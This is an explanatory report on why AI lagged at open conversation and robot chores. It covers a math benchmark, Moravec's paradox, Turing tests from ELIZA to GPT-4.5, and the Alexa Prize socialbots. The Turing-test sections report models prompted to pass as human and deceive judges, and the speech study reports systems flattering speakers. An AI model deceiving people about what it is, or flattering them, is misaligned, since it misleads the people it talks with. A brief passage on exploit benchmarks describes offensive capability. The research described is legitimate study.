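# Open-ended conversation, everyday flexibility and child-level robot skill: AI's long-standing gap and what it says about general AI

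## What the gap is and why it matters for forecasts

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do what people do by thinking, perceiving and talking. Over the decades, programs came to match and then beat experts at chess, algebra and other tasks with clear rules, but machines did badly at things most people do easily, such as keeping up a long conversation, coping with an unfamiliar situation or tidying a room. Many researchers have taken this gap as evidence that a machine with the full range of human abilities is still far off.

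The contrast was unusually sharp in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In the same month, the robotics company Figure reported that its humanoid succeeded 56% of the time on three household chores, including making a bed, in homes new to the robot. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* cites this result and notes that nobody has yet reviewed it independently.

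### The mathematics result

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, launched FrontierMath in November 2024 because the best models had begun to get similar, near-top scores on older mathematics tests. Leading models solved under 2% of the first problems. In 2025 the institute added a harder set, Tier 4. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), most of its problem writers were mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each spent some weeks on a small piece of research in their own field, then turned the result into one question whose answer a program could check.

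Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a specialist needs several hours for a typical FrontierMath problem and several days for the hardest. The model being tested can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns its answer. It earns one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, regardless of the quality of its argument.

When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Across all attempts, the models together had solved three of the original 50 problems, and 量子位 adds that even those solutions relied on correct assumptions the models had not properly justified. Epoch AI wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In June 2026, after an audit, it corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43. On the corrected set, OpenAI reports 83.0% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and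 97.6% for Astra. Epoch AI has published two of the 43 problems and scores models on the other 41, so 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers.

Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved, and Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the strongest systems. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

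There are some reasons for caution. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and the 97.6% is OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, also puts Astra first in mathematics, as Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found, so the privileged access is unlikely to be the whole explanation. (In software engineering the same index has Astra at 164, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.)

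A more substantial limit is that every Tier 4 problem has an answer that some mathematician already knows. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem, and required a proof or disproof that a computer could verify line by line. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. AI is still far from solving all of mathematics, but very few people reach the level needed to settle even two open problems.

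### Narrow and general AI

A narrow AI performs well on one defined kind of task but cannot transfer that skill to other tasks. A classic chess program, for example, can beat a grandmaster but cannot play draughts unless somebody writes a new program. A general AI can do most of what people can do.

Astra doesn't fit either description well. It proves theorems, writes software and operates a computer, so "narrow" no longer suits it. Whether it is close to general AI depends largely on the definition. OpenAI's Charter, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much economically valuable work is physical, and this definition doesn't exclude it. Other definitions cover only work that a person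 could do at a desk.

The difference matters when people forecast the arrival of general AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested at the launch that people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked that arrival, although OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials. Someone who includes physical work in the definition can object that the robot leaves almost half of its chores unfinished, while someone who counts only desk work can accept this and still keep the early date.

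### Moravec's paradox

Machines were surprisingly good at tasks people find hard long before Astra. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Programs of that period could already handle logic, algebra problems and board games. Many leading researchers wrongly assumed that vision and common sense, which seemed much easier, would soon follow.

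The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built his career on the opposite approach, later wrote that AI researchers had equated intelligence with what "highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. They did not count telling a coffee cup from a chair, or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room, because children of four or five do these things without trying.

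The observation is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he wrote that it is "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made a related point two years earlier in *The Society of Mind*, where he wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". In his view, people notice the simple mental processes that go wrong and overlook the complicated ones that run perfectly.

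The psychologist Steven Pinker put the point bluntly in *The Language Instinct* (1994). He wrote that the main lesson of thirty-five years of AI research was that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". His examples were abilities of a four-year-old that adults take for granted: recognising a face, lifting a pencil, walking across a room and answering a question. Moravec's sentence is about perception and movement, but Pinker's list also includes conversation.

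Moravec attributed the gap to evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight, balance and grasp for as long as animals have moved about, so he argued that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience about the world and how to survive in it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and argued that it is effective only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it.

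If this explanation is right, the difficulty of reverse-engineering a human skill should be roughly proportional to how long the skill has been evolving in animals. The oldest skills feel effortless because they are largely unconscious, so effortless skills should be hard to build into a machine, though skills people find difficult may not be. On this account, people find reasoning difficult because they are new to it, not because it is intrinsically hard. Researchers have raised objections to the paradox, but for decades it has been the usual explanation of why robots lag.

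### Performance and competence

The early optimism about AI relied on inferring competence from performance, which works well for people. Performance is success on a particular test, and competence is the broad ability that such success would indicate in a person. Someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly also follow a conversation and find the kitchen. A proof from a machine is much weaker evidence that it can do those other things.

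Another of Astra's results shows the problem even within a single skill. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to historical vulnerabilities might have affected scores of this kind, so it built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Most observers would expect a human expert with a perfect record on the old material to do much better than 39% on the new.

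The newer set may be harder, and it is unclear from the two figures how much of the drop comes from that. GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%, which would fit either explanation. Astra's 39% is not a poor result, since the model found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities along the way, but the perfect score was a bad guide to the extent of its competence.

### Why open-ended tasks are hard

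Much of what people do in a day is open-ended, meaning that nobody can list in advance all the situations that may arise or the responses that would be acceptable. Chess has an astronomical number of positions, but its rules fix every legal move and determine who has won. No such rules exist for tidying a living room. Figure's *Helix Tidies the Living Room* explains that the company considers tidying so difficult for a robot because objects lie in unpredictable places, furniture leaves only narrow paths, and towels and pillows change shape in the hand. Many of the movements need both hands, and others require the robot to free one first.

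Robots can already do acrobatics and dance on stage. *π0.5* (2025), from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, argues that the bigger challenge is doing even a simple task correctly in a new place or with new objects, because every home is different. Engineers cannot write a rule for each home or collect training examples from all of them, so the robot has to do something sensible in situations nobody foresaw.

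A task can be unfamiliar without being open-ended. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, places a model in a small game-like environment without instructions, so the model must work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of these environments. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one that let it keep its reasoning between moves. Both are strong results on unfamiliar material, but ARC Prize declined to call them proof of general AI. It argued that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

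Success is also hard to specify. A program can check a FrontierMath answer in seconds, but it is much less clear what counts as a tidy room, such as whether a book may stay on the arm of the sofa, and less clear still what counts as a good conversation. Anyone measuring progress on such tasks therefore has to choose criteria. Epoch AI assesses robots on reliability, speed relative to a person, cost and operating constraints, and transfer to new environments and objects. A robot can do well on one of these and badly on another, so two honest observers may disagree about how far the gap has closed. The lack of a clear standard also hampers development, because engineers can train a system against an automatic check far more cheaply than against people's opinions of a chat.

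Finally, ordinary tasks are long, and errors compound. Suppose a task has *n* steps and succeeds only if every step does. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. A robot that gets 99% of its steps right will complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time. At 95% per step, it will complete a task of only 20 steps about 36% of the time.

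| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The formula also gives the success rate a robot needs at each step. To finish a 50-step task nine times out of ten, a robot must succeed at each step about 99.8% of the time, which means failing roughly once in 475 steps. This is partly why an impressive demonstration of a single movement is weak evidence that a machine can do a whole chore.

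The model is crude, and its results depend on both of its main assumptions. One is that the steps are independent. In practice, failures may cluster. If the robot succeeds at 99% of steps in half of all homes and 91% in the other half, the average is still 95%, but it completes a 20-step task about 48% of the time instead of 36%. Dependence can also lower the success rate, as when a towel laid slightly crooked makes the next fold more likely to fail.

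The formula also leaves out recovery from mistakes, and this omission probably matters more. People constantly drop things and pick them up again. Suppose the robot notices each failed step and can retry it once, with the same 95% chance of success. The success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and the chance of finishing 20 steps rises from 36% to about 95%. A robot's reliability on long tasks therefore depends heavily on whether it can detect its mistakes and whether it can undo them, as it could with a dropped toy but not a broken glass.

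### From the gap to a forecast

Many researchers have argued from all this that holding a conversation, adapting to an unfamiliar situation and handling everyday objects are part of general intelligence, and that a system without these skills is not a general AI, however well it does at mathematics. Since decades of work by capable people produced little of these skills, they conclude that general AI is distant.

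## Turing tests from ELIZA to GPT-4.5

Conversation has had its own test since 1950, longer than almost any other everyday skill that machines lacked. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question "Can machines think?" He argued that answering that question based on how people commonly use the words would be little better than taking an opinion poll.

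### Turing's game and his prediction

Turing started from a party game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often as before. In the three-party form, which most researchers now treat as the standard Turing test, a judge talks to a person and a machine at once and must say which is human.

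He also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. The machine would then fool at least three judges in ten, which is a fairly low bar, since a judge who tossed a coin would be wrong half the time. People often confuse this prediction with the test, but *Who are you?* (2026) and *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) both point out that the 70% figure was a forecast for around the year 2000, not a pass mark. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, Turing said an actual pass was at least a hundred years away.

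### How ELIZA produced its replies

ELIZA was the first program to give many people the feeling of a conversation. Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described it in 1966. The program worked from a script, a list of keywords with rules attached. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions.

ELIZA built a reply in three steps. It first scanned the sentence for keywords and picked the one ranked highest in the script. It then tried to split the sentence using a template for that keyword. In one of Weizenbaum's examples, the template "0 YOU 0 ME", where each zero stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". Finally, ELIZA used a reassembly rule to put some of these parts into a new sentence. The rule "What makes you think I 3 you"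 inserts the third part, so ELIZA replied, "What makes you think I hate you?" Most templates had several reassembly rules, which the program used in turn to make its replies less repetitive.

The reply sounds attentive, but the rule only matches the positions of words. The same rule would turn "The nurse saw you before she saw me" into "What makes you think I before she saw you?" A longer list of templates would handle this sentence, but no list could cover everything a person might type.

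When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA had nothing to transform, so it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned to something it had stored from an earlier sentence containing "my". In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and the program responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come there. The user supplied all the meaning that makes this link seem perceptive. ELIZA had no facts about boyfriends or bullies, so it could not answer questions about either.

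Weizenbaum made ELIZA imitate a therapist because patients accept apparent ignorance from a therapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Researchers now use the name "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to attribute human qualities to a simple program.

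### The Loebner Prize and Eugene Goostman

The ELIZA effect became a practical problem in 1991, when the American businessman Hugh Loebner began funding an annual Turing test competition. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the best program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. A program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test would win a silver medal and $25,000, and one that also passed with a robotic body would win a gold medal and $100,000.

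The organisers of the first contest thought the programs would have no chance in unrestricted conversation, so they limited each contestant to a single topic and asked the judges to talk naturally and avoid trick questions. Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist won with the topic "whimsical conversation", and five of the ten judges took it for a person. The topic was a clever choice, because a reply that ignores the previous remark can pass for whimsy. The program also imitated human typing errors. Three judges decided that a woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a computer, apparently because she knew too much.

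Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard University, published the best-known criticism of the contest in 1994. He argued that it came far too early to encourage serious research, and compared it to a prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Contestants would have won by putting springs on their shoes, and each year's winner would have had better springs but been no closer to building an aeroplane. Similarly, simple tricks improved a program's chances in the next year's contest more than slow work on language understanding did.

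The organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995 and tried durations from five to 25 minutes, but no program won the silver medal. Loebner died in 2016, and the contest ran for the last time in 2019, by which point visitors were voting for their favourite chatbot instead of trying to tell chatbots from people.

The most famous claim of a pass came from a different event. In June 2014, on the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death, the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. In five-minute conversations, it had convinced a third of its judges that it was human, while the other two thirds identified it as a machine. The organisers had used the 70% figure from Turing's forecast as their pass mark.

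Critics also objected to the character its developers had chosen, a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine. Judges could attribute odd English or gaps in general knowledge to the boy's first language and age. Temtsin and colleagues note that the persona may simply have made the judges more tolerant. ELIZA's therapist role and PC Therapist's whimsy had also given people an innocent explanation for bad replies.

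### Language models in the three-party test

Large language models are neural networks trained to predict text. They generate a reply piece by piece from everything in the conversation so far, instead of looking up a template as ELIZA did. They give a relevant answer to almost any sentence, so they lack ELIZA's most obvious weakness.

The first large experiments used two-party games, in which a judge talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. In an online game called "Human or Not?", more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats, and players facing a bot recognised it 60% of the time, according to *Who are you?*. However, a judge in a two-party game who tends to call everyone human will make any machine look good. In a three-party game, the judge talks to two partners, knows that exactly one is a machine, and can compare them directly. Judges in these games picked out older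 language models more than 90% of the time.

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the first convincing success, first announced in a 2025 preprint. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human the judge had to identify. The judge had five minutes to chat with both the human and the machine in side-by-side windows. Software delayed the machine's messages according to their length, so that its speed would not give it away.

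Much depended on the instructions the researchers gave the models. A basic prompt told a model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human, and gave it useful background such as recent news. A longer "persona" prompt also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this prompt and two of the models after a pilot study of five prompts and seven models.

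The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. At 50%, judges do no better than guessing.

| System and prompt | Win rate, 5 minutes | Win rate, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, basic | 36% | not tested |
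| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic | 21% | not tested |

The five-minute figures come from 1,023 games. The study included ELIZA as a check, because a 50% win rate would be meaningless if judges could not detect a program from the 1960s. Judges detected ELIZA well above chance, though it still fooled nearly a quarter of them. The judges who took GPT-4.5 for the human cannot all have been guessing either, since its win rate was above the 50% that guessing would give, so they found the model more convincing than the person.

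Jones and Bergen explain how a machine could seem more human than real people. Judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write, which can be wrong. Some judges thought ELIZA was the human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. The real people in the games were being themselves, while the model had been told to act like a shy 19-year-old. If the people had received the same instructions, they might have done as well as the model.

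Jones and Bergen argue that needing a persona doesn't undermine the result, because every program needs instructions of some kind, and a model without any would fail by admitting what it is. This is a reasonable defence of the pass. But GPT-4.5's score fell from 73% to 36% with the basic prompt, which stated the goal but not how to achieve it. The longer persona prompt therefore supplied part of the skill that the test is supposed to measure.

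The persona also resembles Eugene Goostman in some respects. Temtsin and colleagues found similar instructions in the earlier two-party experiments, where the prompt told GPT-4 that it was young, not very knowledgeable and bad at maths. However, lowering the judge's expectations explains less of a model's success in a three-party game, because having an excuse for mistakes is not enough to make the model seem more human than the real person the judge is also talking to.

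### A test without a time limit

Temtsin and colleagues, based mainly at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, reached the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo. Thirty-six of the 37 judges identified the machine. The team considers it premature to claim that a machine has passed the test and suggests that short time limits may explain such claims.

The researchers tried to follow Turing's description more closely than anyone before them. The judge and contestants sat in separate rooms on campus, with a laptop for each conversation, and could take as long as they liked. Everyone practised with the chat software and then played a single game. The researchers excluded computer science and philosophy students because Turing had said the judges should not be experts on machines. They also ran 37 games of the original version, in which a man imitates a woman, to get the benchmark Turing had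 proposed.

Judges misidentified the man and the woman in 21 of 37 games (57%), but they were wrong only 3% of the time against the machine, so GPT-4-Turbo failed by a wide margin. If the same 57% threshold applied to Jones and Bergen's participants, GPT-4.5 would still pass, and GPT-5 and LLaMa would be close to the threshold. The comparison is rough because the two groups of judges differed in many ways.

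Researchers disagree about how long Turing meant the game to last. Jones and Bergen treat five minutes as the length he suggested, while Temtsin and colleagues reply that he set no duration and mentioned five minutes only in his forecast. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* likewise describes a game that lasts as long as the interrogator wants.

Time is probably not the main reason for the different results, though. The New Zealand judges took about 14 minutes on average, with a median of 12, and the length of a game had no significant effect on their accuracy. But only one judge was wrong about the machine, so the analysis was unlikely to detect an effect. Jones and Bergen's second experiment provides better evidence. Its 205 new participants had to talk for a full 15 minutes, longer than most of the New Zealand games, and both GPT-5 and LLaMa still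 passed.

The choice of model matters more. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, before GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to other language models because progress has become incremental, but this is hard to reconcile with the results of the 15-minute games.

Their prompt probably hurt the model as well. They told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student at the university and to answer in at most two sentences, using formal language with frequent grammatical errors, which is a strange way for a student to chat. Judges in Jones and Bergen's games cited linguistic style more often than any other reason for their verdicts, so a bad choice of style could make the model easier to identify. Testing both models with both prompts, with and without a time limit, would show how much each factor contributes.

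A Finnish experiment comes closer to separating them. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a three-party test run in Finnish in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 and no time limit. They had preregistered their prediction that the model would fail, because it had presumably seen far less everyday Finnish than English. They let the model write its own persona prompt, which reduces the researchers' part in its performance. Of 36 judges, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided.

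The judges' strategies help to explain the outcome. In 23 cases a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Two of those judgments were correct and 15 were wrong. The model wrote slang well, which the judges did not expect. Questions about the known limits of language models worked better, but judges asked far fewer of them.

The result is weaker than a pass suggests. With so few games, it is also consistent with judges guessing correctly about two-thirds of the time. The researchers told the model how long the human's answer was and asked it to match that length, which removed a possible clue. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the median judge asked only five questions because each participant was also answering somebody else's questions.

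Other work has moved further from Turing's setup. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) tried a variant on nine language-model agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none sustained the game for more than ten rounds. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) collected one judgment from each of 1,920 people on answers written by humans or by GPT-5. Such experiments can measure how well people or models recognise machine text, but they involve little or no sustained conversation.

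### Speech is harder to imitate

All these tests use typed text, so the judges never hear a voice. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe in *Human or Machine?* as the first Turing test for systems that listen and reply in speech. They recorded 28 volunteers talking with nine systems from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and mixed these recordings with conversations between people. On a website, 397 people then listened to recordings and made 2,968 judgments about whether the second speaker was human.

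No system came close to passing. Listeners judged the human speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, compared with 31% for the best system and 7% for the worst. The researchers had removed recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI and had evened out the pauses between speakers, both of which should have helped the machines.

Li and colleagues had annotators rate the recordings on 18 features. The systems scored close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what the other speaker had said, but badly on rhythm, stress, hesitation sounds and emotion in the voice. They also agreed with and praised the other speaker too much. For example, a system might respond to a remark about a five-day holiday in Korea with more enthusiasm than most people would show.

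Speech synthesis explains only part of the gap. The researchers also used text-to-speech software to produce artificial dialogues from scripts, some of which were lightly edited versions of real conversations. These dialogues fooled listeners up to 38% of the time, more often than most of the nine systems, which had to generate their own words and tone.

The researchers also checked whether longer recordings made the machines easier to spot. They found no significant trend, and accuracy on the human–machine recordings stayed between 77% and 86% for every duration. This suggests that a few seconds are enough to notice an artificial voice. But every recording lasted less than a minute and the listeners could not ask questions, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether a system could keep up its side of a conversation for half an hour.

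### From fifteen minutes to a long conversation

Among typed tests, Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games are the best evidence about longer conversations. The median conversation had 22 messages, or about 11 exchanges, compared with four exchanges in the five-minute games. The result rules out the idea that language models pass only because judges run out of time after a handful of messages.

How much further it extends depends on how often a model makes slips that reveal it is a machine. The chance of at least one slip grows over a conversation, just as a robot's chance of making an error grows over a chore. If each exchange has a 5% chance of containing a slip that the judge notices, the chance of detection is 19% after four exchanges, 43% after 11 and 90% after 44, which is about an hour at the same pace.

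The data on LLaMa leave both possibilities open. Both experiments included participants recruited through Prolific, and against them LLaMa won 65% of the five-minute games and 56% of the 15-minute games with the same type of prompt. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine, so there may have been no decline. If the decline was real, it corresponds to a slip in roughly 2% of exchanges, and at that rate the model would win only about 27% of hour-long games. The rate might also rise over time, since language models tend to lose track of earlier material over many turns. Jones and Bergen suggest testing games of an hour or several hours next.

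Judges would also have to test for the right abilities. In the five-minute games, only 12% of conversations tested knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk about daily life or personal details, which a persona prompt prepares a model for. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, although those judges may simply have been more skilful. A friend or colleague would make other demands, such as returning to a disagreement from last week or expecting the other person to remember a plan.

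Another reason not to treat the win rate as a measure of conversational skill is that GPT-4o with the basic prompt did no better than ELIZA, even though GPT-4o can explain a tax form or discuss a novel and ELIZA can't. GPT-4o lost because its helpful, well-informed style made it seem like a machine, while some judges decided that a partner was human because it didn't know something. Jones told UC San Diego Today, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test is "a game about lying for the models", and Jones and Bergen conclude that it measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence.

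This weakens the test as evidence on either side of the debate about general AI, though some forecasting questions still use it as a condition. A pass does refute the claim that machines cannot hold a short, unrestricted conversation without people noticing that they are machines, a claim that was true for about seventy years. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to keep typing until the time was up, however dull the exchange became. Amazon's Alexa Prize instead gave chat programs the goal of keeping people willingly engaged for twenty minutes.

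## The Alexa Prize and the twenty-minute conversation

The Alexa Prize was a contest in which university teams built socialbots, programs that chat about any everyday topic instead of completing a task such as setting a timer. Amazon launched it in 2016 and held five rounds, the last in 2023. People in the United States could talk to the socialbots through their Alexa devices. Users knew they were talking to a machine, so the teams did not have to deceive anyone.

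### What a team had to do to win

Amazon offered a $1 million research grant to the university of the first team to build a socialbot that could talk coherently and engagingly for 20 minutes. According to Amazon's announcement of the 2023 results, a panel of judges had to give the socialbot a composite score of at least 4.0 out of 5. They also had to find that at least two-thirds of their conversations with it in the final round stayed coherent and engaging for at least 20 minutes. This grand prize was separate from the first-place prize in each round, which was $250,000 in 2023.

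Amazon's research papers describe the goal more loosely. Khatri, Pan and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* that the rating should come from "humans interacting with" the socialbots, and the papers on the next two rounds repeat this wording. Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, refer to "users" and extend the target to "20 minutes or more". These summaries omit the two-thirds condition and do not clearly distinguish judges from ordinary users.

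For most of the contest, an ordinary user said "Alexa, let's chat", and Alexa connected them to one of the socialbots without naming the team that built it. The user could leave at any time. Afterwards, Alexa asked how they felt about speaking with this socialbot again, and they answered with a rating from one to five.

In the 2018 final, by contrast, one person talked to the socialbot while three judges listened. Each judge independently signalled when they thought the conversation was no longer coherent and engaging enough to continue, and it officially ended at the second signal. The judges then rated it, so the person talking to the socialbot decided neither the conversation's length nor its score.

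### One sentence on its way through a socialbot

Stanford University's Chirpy Cardinal reached the final in 2020, and its developers were unusually open about its faults. *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (Paranjape, See and colleagues, 2020) includes an invented sample conversation in which the socialbot asks whether the user has seen any movies recently. The user answers, "I saw The Matrix." The socialbot goes through six stages before it replies.

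Alexa's speech recognition software first turned the user's speech into text, without capital letters or punctuation. The team had no access to the audio, so it could not check the text for errors. If a user mentioned the film *Ford v Ferrari*, the text might read "four v ferrari", which matches no film. The team partly solved this by also searching for titles that sound similar. The socialbot's language model was also much more likely to answer a question that ended in a question mark, so the team had to train a separate classifier to recognise questions and restore the mark.

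**Language understanding.** The program then had to work out what the user was talking about. Chirpy Cardinal could discuss anything with a Wikipedia article, so it needed to link "the matrix" to the right one. For each phrase *s* and article *E*, it calculated

score(*s*, *E*) = views(*E*) × P(*s* | *E*)

where views(*E*) is the number of times people opened the article in a month, and P(*s* | *E*) is the share of Wikipedia's links to the article that use the phrase as their text. A famous film therefore beats an obscure album of the same name. An article normally needed a score above 10,000 to become the topic, but if the socialbot had just asked for a film, 1,000 was enough for a film.

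Paranjape and colleagues found this component one of the hardest to build. Ordinary words such as "cat" have Wikipedia articles too, so the program sometimes picked up a topic the user had not meant or missed one the user did mean.

Another classifier labelled each remark as, for example, an opinion, a complaint or a positive answer. The team trained it on conversations with Gunrock, the socialbot that had won in 2018. It achieved an F1 score of 0.78 on those conversations, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. The classifier was so narrow that its score fell to 0.53 on conversations with Chirpy Cardinal, another socialbot in the same contest. The score rose to 0.81 after the team labelled 2,407 of its own examples by hand.

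The dialogue manager kept track of the current topic, now *The Matrix*, and of whether the user wanted to change it. Hand-written patterns caught phrases such as "can we talk about" and "change the subject". Users often hinted instead, for example by asking "do you just keep talking", and the socialbot had to guess whether they wanted to leave. It also had to decide whether it or the user should lead. The team wanted users to choose topics, but many could not think of one when the socialbot kept asking.

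Several modules then tried to produce a reply at the same time. The Movies module followed a script that asked for the user's opinion, offered a fun fact and moved on to one of the actors. Another module paraphrased Wikipedia articles, sometimes getting the facts wrong. For the Opinion module, the team collected 900,000 tweets in which people explained why they liked or disliked something, and approved 1,012 of the reasons, covering 109 harmless topics. In the sample conversation, the socialbot tells a cat lover that cats don't respect its personal space.

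A fourth module used GPT-2, an early large language model, to chat about the user's day and feelings. It often asked for information the user had already given, made unfounded assumptions or confused its own remarks with the user's. It also replied blandly to short answers such as "okay". Most conversations with it stopped making sense after a few turns, so the team limited its role. On average it made 2.75 remarks before another module took over.

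**Ranking.** Each module gave its reply a priority, and the socialbot used the reply with the highest one. A module in the middle of a good exchange could normally continue, but another could interrupt if the user seemed to want something else. Earlier in the sample conversation, the word "movie" lets the Movies module interrupt the chat about the user's day. The scheme is simple and easy to adjust, but because each module sets the priority of its own reply, a scripted module that reacts to a keyword can displace a more relevant answer. If no module had a suitable reply, the socialbot used a fallback, and conversations that relied on fallbacks tended to receive lower ratings.

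**Speech output.** Finally, Alexa read out the chosen reply, "Nice! Did you like The Matrix?" Speech has limits even when the pronunciation is correct. A reader can skim a long answer or look through a table of contents, but a listener has to wait and cannot easily find out what else the socialbot can talk about. The wait before the reply matters too. GPT-2 was usually the slowest part of Chirpy Cardinal, and the team shortened the conversation history it received to save time.

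Errors at an early stage carried over to later ones. For example, the team tried to let users ask questions about news articles. One program replaced each word such as "he" with the name it referred to, and a second program looked for the answer in the article. When the first made a mistake, the second received the wrong question. Users also asked questions such as "why did they do that?", which the article often did not answer. The team found the feature too unreliable and did not have time to fix it.

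Errors also added up over a conversation. Khatri and colleagues report that human annotators judged about 13% of the socialbots' responses incorrect towards the end of the 2017 semifinals, and about 11% at the same point in 2018. At the lower rate, a 20-minute conversation with 60 replies would contain six or seven incorrect ones, which is a lot for a person to overlook.

### The results

The first two rows of the table give the winning teams' scores in finals with judges. The other rows give ratings by ordinary users. For 2020, 2021 and 2023, they show the best weekly average rating and the best 90th-percentile duration that any socialbot achieved at the end of the last feedback phase. The 2018 figures come from Khatri and colleagues, the 2020 figures from Gabriel, Liu and colleagues' *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*, the 2021 figures from Hu, Liu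 and colleagues' *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, and the 2023 figures from Johnston and colleagues.

| Year | Who rated | Rating out of 5 | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Judges (winner: Sounding Board, University of Washington) | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s (average) |
| 2021 | Judges (winner: Alquist, Czech Technical University) | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s |
| 2018 | Users | 3.61 | 2 min 18 s (median) |
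| 2020 | Users | 3.71 | 14 min 19 s (90th percentile) |
| 2021 | Users | 3.56 | 12 min 7 s (90th percentile) |
| 2023 | Users | 3.50 | 9 min 8 s (90th percentile) |

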